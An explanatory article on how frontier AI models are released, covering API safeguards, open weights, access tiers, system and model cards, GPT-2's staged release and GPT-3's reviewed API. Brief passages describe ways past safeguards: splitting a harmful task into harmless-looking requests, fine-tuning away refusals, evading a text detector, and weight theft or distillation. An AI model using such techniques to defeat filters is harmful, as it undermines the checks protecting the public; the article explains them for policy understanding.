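# How frontier AI models are released: API access, tiers and system cards, 2019 to 2026

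## What is decided when a frontier model is released

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write text and code, answer questions, interpret images and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies develop them, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build. Most of these developers keep the finished model on servers they own or rent. People use it through an app such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. Researchers call this structured access. Other developers, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have published models that anyone may download.

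When releasing a frontier model, the developer must decide who gets access, which capabilities they can use, which safeguards apply, and what evidence to publish about the model's abilities and risks. The options depend on where the model runs and what surrounds it.

### The model, its weights and the system around it

A frontier model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple, connected computing units. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the network performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model or alter it through further training, called fine-tuning.

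The product that people use contains more than the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components. In its example, GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models of different sizes to a chat window, web access, content processing and links to other applications. A filter that blocks harmful requests is also part of the system, so a developer can tighten or loosen it without changing the weights, and can offer the same model in a cautious version and a permissive one.

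Bengio and colleagues also separate two acts that everyday speech runs together as "release". Deployment means putting a system into use with its tools and interfaces, and a developer can deploy a system internally, for its own staff, as well as to customers. Model release means making the model itself accessible to others, as downloadable weights or through an API alone. An API launch is usually both at once, since customers reach the model only through the provider's accounts and filters. Between complete secrecy and complete openness lie several levels of access:

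| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model in one particular app | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the hosted model to their own needs | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
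| Open weights, data and code | Also study and run the training code, with or without licence restrictions | BigScience's BLOOM (with restrictions) |

The largest step on this scale is to open weights, because the model can then run outside the developer's servers. With any more restricted release, every use of the model passes through equipment the provider controls.

### The path of one API request

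A shop might build a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's API. When a visitor types a question, the shop's software sends it to OpenAI as a request. A series of checks takes place between the request and the answer. Some overlap in time, but their logical order is fairly simple.

The request carries an API key, a secret string that ties it to one project within the shop's account. OpenAI's servers check whether that project may use the requested model. If not, the request can fail with the error `model_not_found`. According to *Rate limits*, in OpenAI's developer documentation, a key may lack access to a model that the customer can see in the dashboard. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist security model, customers must also register the internet addresses from which they will send requests, as OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains. The servers check permissions on every request, so once the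 provider withdraws a permission, they refuse later requests that need it.

The developer also sets rate limits, which cap how many requests and tokens a customer may send in a given time. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. OpenAI counts each request as the maximum answer length the customer has allowed or the estimated length of the request itself, whichever is larger. A request over the limit returns error 429, often with a waiting time, and failed attempts also count towards the limit. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a method called a token bucket, in which the allowance refills continuously up to a maximum instead of resetting at fixed intervals. Under a limit of 60 requests a minute, a customer who had used up the allowance would regain about one request every second. Rate limits protect the servers and slow down bulk abuse, but they don't depend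 on what a request contains.

Input screening uses a safety classifier, a separate model that scores what users type for risk. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, written for GPT-5, an organisation whose requests repeatedly score high receives errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. OpenAI also scans images and files on arrival for child sexual abuse material.

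If the request passes, the model runs on the provider's hardware and answers, or refuses if its developer has trained it to turn down such requests. OpenAI distinguishes such a refusal from a system-level block, in which the surrounding software stops the request, slows it or sends it to a different model. The provider can also monitor the model and intervene while it runs. Bengio and colleagues list the model's internal states and its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering) among the points where a provider can do this, but they judge current methods for both unreliable.

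Output screening checks the model's answers. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI may run an extra automated check on responses to some biology or cybersecurity requests before sending them, and the customer may receive nothing if the response fails. Answers normally stream, appearing piece by piece while the model is still writing, but OpenAI can hold the stream back until a check has finished. For customers whose data it has agreed not to keep, OpenAI may also return an error in the middle of a stream.

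The provider then logs the exchange. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, answers and classifier results for up to 30 days to look for abuse. These records can help detect an evasion technique that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. For example, the user asks in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which wires to touch together. A filter that checks one request at a time has little to flag, because the pattern shows only across requests.

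Many businesses do not want a supplier to store their data, and OpenAI lets approved customers choose zero data retention, which keeps their content out of its abuse logs, except for images that its scanner flags as possible child abuse. Anthropic, by contrast, required business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI was then testing a way to detect misuse across related interactions without retaining the data. It now documents this as an option that requires customers to set up their own storage.

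The provider bills last, charging for the tokens the request used. That spending also counts in the first checks on later requests. When an organisation reaches an enforced spending limit, OpenAI refuses further requests until someone raises the limit or the month ends. Anthropic labels the equivalent error a rate-limit error but gives no waiting time, since retrying a minute later would not help.

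The provider can refuse a request at the key check, the rate limit, either screen or the spending limit. It can observe content during screening and afterwards in the logs. How precisely it can revoke access depends partly on the customer. OpenAI doesn't deal directly with its customers' users, so it invites customers to attach an optional safety identifier to each request, a scrambled code that stands for one user. If OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity, it can use the identifier to suspend only the person responsible, but without one it may suspend the whole organisation. OpenAI warns that a blocked user may open a new account with the customer unless the customer prevents it.

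OpenAI expects its screens to flag some legitimate security research, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. One crowdsourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

### What changes when the weights are public

A person who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computer or cloud account. The developer never receives their requests, so it cannot cancel a key, enforce a spending limit or search logs. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers publish a safety classifier with the weights, but users can leave it out. Refusal behavior trained into the model remains in the downloaded weights, although fine-tuning can remove it.

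The developer of an open-weight model also cannot take it back after release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies. Bengio and colleagues note that this stops many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere. The developer also cannot fix a flaw for every user at once, as the provider of a hosted model can, and can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it.

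Developers therefore have to do most of the work of limiting harm before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses this because open-weight models have come close to closed ones. It cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail by six months to a year. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A single test is weak evidence about the gap in other fields, but biological weapons are among the risks that worry developers most.

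The developer's loss of control is also much of the appeal of open weights. A hospital or law firm can use such a model without sending sensitive records to another company. Researchers can examine it directly, and people with modest budgets can adapt it to languages that the large developers neglect. Bengio and colleagues suggest that for models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the added risk. For stronger models, they describe a test of marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up.

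Hosting keeps a model contained only as long as nobody steals the weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft, but they doubt that data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers. Even when the weights stay private, some capability can leak through ordinary use, because a developer can train another model on the stronger model's answers, a method called distillation.

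### Three meanings of "tier"

Hosted access lets a provider treat customers differently, and the industry uses the word "tier" for three separate ways of doing so.

A model tier is a level within a family of models that differ in capability, speed and price. OpenAI's current family consists of Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna.

A usage tier is an account level that sets how much a customer may send. OpenAI has three paid tiers, Build, Launch and Grow, which an organisation reaches by buying a total of $5, $100 and $500 of credit. Their monthly ceilings are $500, $5,000 and $200,000. Anthropic's tiers, from lowest to highest, are Start, Build and Scale. Anthropic assigns them automatically, and customers cannot move up by making a purchase.

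An access tier is a level of permission that a customer gets only after vetting. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity work, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in which its models refuse fewer security-related requests.

One customer can have a place in all three schemes. Suppose a security firm has bought $500 of credit and reached the Grow tier. It may now send GPT-6 Sol up to 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute, but its spending does not relax the safeguards, because OpenAI treats rate limits and access to models separately. If OpenAI then approves the firm for Daybreak Blue, Sol will refuse fewer of its security requests. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on Astra for Blue customers and reduces them only for Red customers.

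### Model cards and system cards

The published evidence is usually a model card or a system card. A model card is a short document about a trained model. According to Bengio and colleagues, it typically covers the model's purpose, guidelines for its use, its training data, its benchmark results and its safety features. A system card is the developer's account of the model as deployed, covering its safeguards, the tests for dangerous behaviour and the reasons for releasing it. Current system cards also tend to report whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards.

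Developers use the terms "model card" and "system card" inconsistently. Bengio and colleagues define "model card" in their glossary but not "system card". Of the documents they cite, OpenAI's on GPT-5 and Anthropic's on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are system cards, while Google's on Gemini 3 Pro is a model card. Whether a test covered the bare model or the model with its filters matters more than the document's title. Results for a bare model show what its weights can do, which matters if someone steals or downloads them. An ordinary customer uses the model with its filters on and may get much less out of it. A vetted customer, for whom the provider has relaxed those filters, falls in between, so one set of results cannot describe all three situations.

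### Answers that a developer can change, and answers that it cannot

A developer that hosts its model can answer the four questions differently for different customers, and can revise the answers after launch. OpenAI, for example, required individual Daybreak users to secure their accounts with a physical security key by 1 October 2026 or lose access. A developer can also vary the answers by programming interface. Approved customers get fewer refusals from GPT-6.1 Terra through OpenAI's Responses API, but standard safeguards through the older Chat Completions interface.

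When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can obtain them, and the developer cannot later withdraw access. The release also sets a minimum for the model's capabilities, which users can extend by fine-tuning, and users can remove the safeguards. The developer can still improve the evidence about the model after release by publishing further tests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore singles out two choices at deployment, the release channel and the documentation that accompanies the weights.

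Outsiders depend more on that documentation when they have less access to the model. Researchers who doubt a claim about an open-weight model can download it and run their own tests. They can send requests to a hosted model, within its rate limits and through its filters, but they cannot inspect its weights or test it with the safeguards switched off. They cannot send requests at all to a model that a company uses only internally, and Bengio and colleagues count such models among those the public knows least about.

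## 2019: GPT-2's staged release and the first model cards

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for a page or more. It declined to publish the full version, although AI researchers usually shared their trained models at the time. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

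OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. About half its samples were reasonable on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI worried that such models lower the cost of producing fake content, and listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing emails. It therefore released a much smaller version, along with code for generating text, and withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code.

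### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI released the remaining GPT-2 models over the following nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, gives the sequence of releases. The AI news site Synced (2019) covered the last release on 5 November.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
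|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | The first version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | An updated report, a stronger detector |

OpenAI's early posts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

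In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it introduced staged release, in which it would publish a family of models gradually, smallest first, and use the time between releases to study the risks and how people used each model. Larger models wrote more coherently, so OpenAI wanted findings from the smaller ones before deciding on the next. It judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the first, but thought that many others could already train something similar.

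OpenAI also shared the larger models privately with four universities and institutes. Some partners received the model itself under a non-commercial agreement, and some could generate text through a secure interface. The agreement limited them to approved uses and required a progress update every four weeks. Partners also had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. These agreements took a long time to negotiate. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting participants once and then giving them several models on the same terms, which is similar to the access tiers of 2026.

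### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to identify as machine-written. In May, OpenAI tested a simple detector based on the frequency of words and word pairs. Half the test samples were written by people, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The detector was right 88% of the time with the smallest model and 74% with the largest. When OpenAI restricted GPT-2 to the 40 most likely words at each step, which makes its text more predictable, the figures rose to 97% and 93%.

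For the November release, OpenAI built a stronger detector by training RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. The detector recognised the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 5,000 of every 100,000 genuine posts a website checks. Users could also alter the model to escape detection. In an earlier test, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews without updating the detector, and accuracy fell to 76%.

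Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied whether people believed GPT-2's text. In their first experiments, a person selected the best samples. In one group, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up in October, no one selected the samples. Each of the three larger models wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and other unwanted text. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

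The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the 1.5-billion model 6.91. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, although the largest received 19 perfect scores and the 774-million model 14. Many readers noticed mistakes and explained them away. Some suspected the story was fake news, but nobody said they thought a machine had written it.

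OpenAI cited the small gain in credibility from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters as a reason to release the largest model. This is an early example of judging marginal risk. Each release raised the baseline for judging the next one, so increases that seemed acceptable one at a time could add up. Credibility rose more between 355 and 774 million parameters, but OpenAI had already published the 774-million model when Kreps and McCain completed their follow-up survey. The survey was also narrow, because it used only one news story as its starting point and had no results for the smallest model.

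The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism tested the more specific danger of extremist propaganda by fine-tuning GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. The resulting models produced propaganda that mostly kept to the ideology of the texts they were trained on. Another research group's detector had worked fairly well on ordinary GPT-2 text but missed most of this propaganda.

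OpenAI monitored forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which had declined by mid-May, but no sign that anyone had written code to do so. It could not observe governments or skilled criminal groups in this way, so its finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" mainly applies to less capable people who discussed their plans in public.

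### The objections and OpenAI's replies

Many researchers thought OpenAI wanted publicity. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Some called the model nothing special and saw no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming too dangerous to release. OpenAI's own monitoring gives this complaint some support, because OpenAI attributed the forum talk about misuse it found to the media attention that followed the announcement.

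Another complaint was that other scientists could not fully check OpenAI's results without the training data and code. The November release only partly solved this. According to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), OpenAI never published the training data or the code. Two Brown students built a substitute dataset, OpenWebText, which became the most downloaded of some 20,000 datasets on the hosting site Hugging Face in early 2023.

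Critics could also point out that the harms were hypothetical. OpenAI replied that it could not see every threat, and it treated the lack of observed misuse as one reason to continue the staged release. Jack Clark, who helped write the February announcement, later became more cautious about such predictions. In remarks that Willison (2024) quoted, Clark said that using imagined future risks to justify present policy is a big problem. He still supported the announcement's proposal that governments monitor the effects of AI more systematically.

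Some researchers argued that release would help defenders. Tests had shown that GROVER, a model similar to GPT-2 that writes fake news, was also good at detecting it. OpenAI answered that a release also enables misuse and that detectors fail. Its experiments also weakened the technical argument for release, since RoBERTa, which does not generate text, detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 model of equivalent size did.

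The hardest objection to answer was that others could build the model themselves. OpenAI had conceded this in February, but argued that withholding GPT-2 would initially limit how many organisations could publish such a model and would give researchers time to discuss what to do.

### OpenGPT-2

On 20 August OpenAI said that nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Before the end of the month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown with no previous experience in language modelling, released one.

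*OpenGPT-2* describes how Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues replicated GPT-2. They adapted GROVER's published code to GPT-2's training task. Following OpenAI's outline, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They removed Wikipedia pages, which several standard tests draw on, and then non-English text, near-duplicates and very short documents. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and their attempts to contact the GPT-2 researchers failed. Google provided the cloud computing for training, worth about $50,000. On most test datasets, their model predicted text about as well as the original. They argued that because so many people could repeat the work, publishing the model was a reasonable step towards defending against misuse.

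Withholding the largest model kept a model of that size from the public for about six months. OpenAI published its own version about ten weeks later. The delay mattered even less for organisations with good engineers, since OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The cost of copying it also kept falling. About five years later, Andrej Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*.

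Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his own full-size version of GPT-2 on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. Solaiman and colleagues record that he changed his mind after talking to researchers, which delayed the release. But such restraint works only if everyone who can build the model agrees to it, and the Brown students did not.

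By November other developers had trained larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, told MIT Technology Review that it had been "a useful experiment". Other researchers said that the replications had made withholding the models pointless. Both judgements are fair, since the delay did little to limit access to the capability but gave OpenAI and its partners time to run studies before the whole family was released.

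### The model card

The model card came out of research on bias. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with each trained model. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. People discovered these faults only after the systems were in use, and any documentation gave little warning.

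Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report a model's performance separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they cited a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges ruled against her because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so separate figures for women and for Black people hid the exclusion of Black women.

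The proposed card has nine sections:

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact |
| Intended use | Expected uses and users, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, and the score at which the model makes a decision |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, how the developer prepared them |
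| Training data | The same details where possible, otherwise at least how groups are distributed in the data |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and further advice |

The first worked example is a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Its "smiling" labels were wrong more often for older men than for other groups, and it missed a larger share of real smiles among men than among women. A single accuracy figure would have hidden both problems. The card also warns against using the model to judge emotions. The dataset did not record race or skin type, so the card could not report differences of the kind Buolamwini had exposed.

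The second example is a classifier that rates how toxic a comment is, which the Google-affiliated company Jigsaw offered through an API. The testers put different identity words into the same template sentences, so that differences in the scores would reflect those words. The first version performed poorly on sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", but the fifth treated the terms much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with every new version, and that making cards a standard part of API launches could help them find such faults earlier.

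*"Model Cards for Model Reporting"* (2019) lets companies keep proprietary details private and acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. According to the paper, cards were unlikely to be standardised enough in the near term to prevent misleading claims. It also recommends outside audits and adversarial testing. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that cards may serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

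OpenAI published a card for GPT-2 based on this proposal, but the format was hard to apply. A smile detector has one task and a correct answer for each photograph, so its developer can calculate error rates by group, whereas GPT-2 could write about almost anything. To look for bias, OpenAI's researchers collected at least 100 continuations of each of several openings and sorted them by hand. They found, for example, that the model usually described a criminal as a man. They acknowledged that no standard method existed and that their tests were far from complete.

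### What later developers took from 2019

Developers continued to use staged release after GPT-2, but the stages changed. OpenAI had released small GPT-2 models before larger ones and ended by making the weights public. A developer can also keep one model on its servers and gradually give more groups of users access, and OpenAI later argued that an API is safer than open release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a staged release that went wrong. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

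OpenAI chose its own partners for private early testing and could block their publications on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors don't have to fear losing access after an unflattering report.

Model cards became common on Hugging Face, where *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them. Mitchell and colleagues had intended a model to get a card only after a careful review found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the risks. Their nine-section format had no section for that review, and OpenAI explained its reasons for releasing GPT-2 in a separate report.

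## 2020 to 2022: GPT-3 is offered through a reviewed API

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI launched an API for its new language model, GPT-3, but did not release the weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. Anyone could download GPT-2 by then, but customers could use GPT-3 only by sending text to the API and receiving text in return.

OpenAI (2020) described the interface as "text in, text out". A customer's software sent a passage of text, called a prompt, and the model returned a continuation. Developers could set up a new task by writing a few examples into the prompt. For instance, to turn plain English into computer commands, they listed a few instructions with the matching commands, then added a new instruction and let GPT-3 continue the pattern. How well this worked depended on how complex the task was.

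The API started as a private beta, a trial for customers OpenAI had approved. According to VentureBeat, the first two months were free, and Reddit, the search company Algolia and several others had tried the API before the launch. Everyone else had to apply and wait, and by September 2020 OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020).

### Why OpenAI kept the weights

OpenAI wanted revenue to pay for its research, safety and policy work. It also argued that few organisations could run such a large model themselves, so an API would bring the technology to smaller businesses. VentureBeat cited estimates that GPT-3 needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory and had cost over $12 million to train.

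OpenAI argued that an API was safer than publishing its models because it could not predict how people would use them. If a use turned out to be harmful, the company could withdraw the customer's access, which it could not do once a model was published.

These reasons all favoured an API, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. A company that needed revenue would have had good reason to keep GPT-3 private even if the model had been harmless.

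### The production review

Developers in the beta could experiment freely, but they needed OpenAI's approval before offering an application to the public. In this production review, OpenAI asked five main questions:

- Does OpenAI currently support this use?
- How open-ended is the application?
- How risky is it?
- How does the developer plan to deal with misuse?
- Who will use it?

According to *Exploring GPT-3*, a developers' handbook from Packt, applicants used a form to provide their contact details, a LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration of their app and their plans for growth.

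OpenAI paid particular attention to how open-ended an application was. If an application let anyone produce large amounts of text from any prompt, its users would have almost all of GPT-3's capabilities without being reviewed themselves. Developers could reduce this risk by having a person check the output, filtering it, limiting its length or restricting the topics.

OpenAI sorted uses into broad groups in its guidelines. It considered extracting keywords from a passage generally safe, judged tools for writing social media posts case by case, and banned spam. The handbook's sample application answered questions only from a file of answers the developer supplied. Such an application was "almost-always approvable" under the guidelines, although approval was not guaranteed.

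A developer could narrow an application through the prompt alone. Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) gives the example of a mathematics chatbot whose software places several sample questions and answers before each user's question. One sample pairs a question about the 1996 US presidential election with the answer that the chatbot only answers questions about mathematics. The developer hopes that GPT-3 will then turn away other unrelated questions. OpenAI could monitor the prompts and notice if the developer later made the chatbot more open-ended than promised.

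OpenAI could also act against an application that was already running. Jason Rohrer, an independent game developer, had built Project December, a website where people could talk to GPT-3 chatbots or design their own. One man used it to imitate his dead fiancée. Futurism reports that OpenAI told Rohrer to shut the project down or dilute it to prevent possible misuse. On 1 September 2021 he posted that OpenAI had sent a "death sentence" for Samantha, the site's main chatbot. NDTV reported that he also called the company's staff unimaginative and uncurious. A commentator at The Next Web (2021) defended OpenAI and dismissed Project December as snake oil.

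Project December was open-ended by design, which was what OpenAI's reviewers were most wary of. The reports describe possible misuse but do not establish that the site had harmed anyone. If Rohrer had built it on a downloaded model, he could have ignored OpenAI's ultimatum.

### Four engines and their prices

OpenAI's first model tiers were the four main versions of GPT-3, which it called engines: Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. Packt's *Introducing Davinci, Babbage, Curie, and Ada* explains that Davinci was the largest and most capable, but cost more to use. A developer might therefore use Davinci for difficult writing and a smaller engine for sorting messages into categories.

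Customers had to work out the sizes of the smaller engines for themselves. EleutherAI, a collective that builds open models, ran standard language tests on them through the API and compared the scores with those OpenAI had published for GPT-3 models of known size. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible ending for a passage, Ada scored 43.4% and the 350-million-parameter model 43.6%. Babbage was equally close to the 1.3-billion model, and Curie scored about one percentage point above the 6.7-billion model. EleutherAI warned that these comparisons gave only rough estimates of size, because its test set-up might differ slightly from OpenAI's and OpenAI was probably still adjusting the engines.

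OpenAI started charging on 1 October 2020. The researcher Gwern Branwen posted the plans on Reddit, and The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API* lists them:

| Plan | Monthly price | Tokens included | Each further 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Free | 100,000, or three months' use if that ended sooner | Not offered |
| Create | $100 | 2 million | 8 cents |
| Build | $400 | 10 million | 6 cents |
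| Scale | By negotiation | By negotiation | By negotiation |

OpenAI counted the tokens in both the prompt and the answer, according to Synced's *Is OpenAI’s GPT-3 API Beta Pricing Too Rich for Researchers?* (2020). Three words make roughly four tokens, based on the complete works of Shakespeare. Synced put these at 900,000 words, and Tech Monitor (2020) reported OpenAI's count of 1.2 million tokens.

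Suppose a shop wanted to summarise 5,000 customer emails in a month. A 300-word email takes 400 tokens and a 75-word summary takes 100, so the job needs 2.5 million tokens. On the Create plan, the first 2 million tokens would cost $100 and the remaining half million would cost $40, for a total of $140.

If the shop put two sample emails with their summaries into every prompt to show GPT-3 what to write, each request would grow from 500 tokens to 1,500 and the whole job to 7.5 million. The cost on the Create plan would rise to $540, so the Build plan would be cheaper at $400, or 8 cents an email. The free plan would cover only 66 emails.

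Later the choice of engine made a much larger difference to the bill. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* gives the price of each engine before and after a cut on 1 September 2022. Here is the same job of 7.5 million tokens at those prices:

| Engine | Approximate parameters | Cost before the cut | Cost after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 350 million | $6 | $3 |
| Babbage | 1.3 billion | $9 | $3.75 |
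| Curie | 6.7 billion | $45 | $15 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | $450 | $150 |

The 2020 prices alarmed some developers with popular free products. Murat Ayfer ran PhilosopherAI, a website that generated philosophical arguments, and estimated that it had used 400 million tokens in two or three weeks. He expected to pay at least $4,000 a month, but on the Build plan that many tokens would have cost $23,800. He later told Tech Monitor that the cost of the site's use so far was close to $18,000. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, said OpenAI seemed willing to make deals but that the prices favoured established companies. OpenAI, however, had hoped the API would help smaller ones.

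### Growth and the end of the waiting list

In September 2020 OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services. OpenAI said the deal would not affect API customers. Microsoft announced the first such product in May 2021, a feature of Power Apps, its software for building applications with little or no code, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released*. People could therefore use GPT-3 through Microsoft's software as well as through applications that OpenAI had reviewed.

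By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and tens of thousands of developers were building on the API. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports an average output of 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI still reviewed every application before launch and required safety measures such as rate limits, user verification or human checks. It also tested applications for weaknesses and built a filter that labelled text safe, sensitive or unsafe. It set the filter to be cautious, so the filter flagged more harmless text by mistake.

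OpenAI ended the API waiting list on 18 November 2021, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start immediately (OpenAI, 2021). New content rules prohibited hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult material, political influence, spam, deception and malware. OpenAI banned adult material partly because its systems could not reliably tell harmful from acceptable material.

James Kobielus, an analyst at the research firm TDWI, welcomed the safeguards but told AIwire that the adult-content rule could apply to serious literature such as James Joyce's *Ulysses*. He also asked how OpenAI chose its list of supported countries, which left out Cuba, Iran and Russia, and who would decide to change it.

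Some reporters could not tell whether OpenAI would keep reviewing individual applications. IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* notes that OpenAI did not answer the question before publication. The review outlasted the waiting list by almost a year. The change history in OpenAI's *Usage policies* shows that from 25 October 2022 developers still submitted their applications but no longer had to wait for approval. On 9 November OpenAI dropped registration as well and relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations, so it could learn that an application was harmful only once the application was running.

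OpenAI had some reason to trust monitoring, because the misuse it found often differed from the misuse it had planned for. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported stopping hundreds of people or groups who had tried to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but it also found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had capped the length of answers because propagandists used to write long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater danger.

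OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to act where it had no clear policy. Its count of hundreds covers only the misuse it detected, and it published no estimate of how much it missed.

### The case for structured access

Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, used the GPT-3 API as his main early example of structured access. He argued that the debate after GPT-2 had focused too much on which information developers should publish. A model's weights are a file that people can read and copy, but they are also a tool when run on suitable hardware. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the file.

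Shevlane divides the developer's controls into use controls, which limit who may use a system and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop people from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. A developer can build use controls into the software, for example by training a model to avoid certain outputs, or into procedures such as OpenAI's production review.

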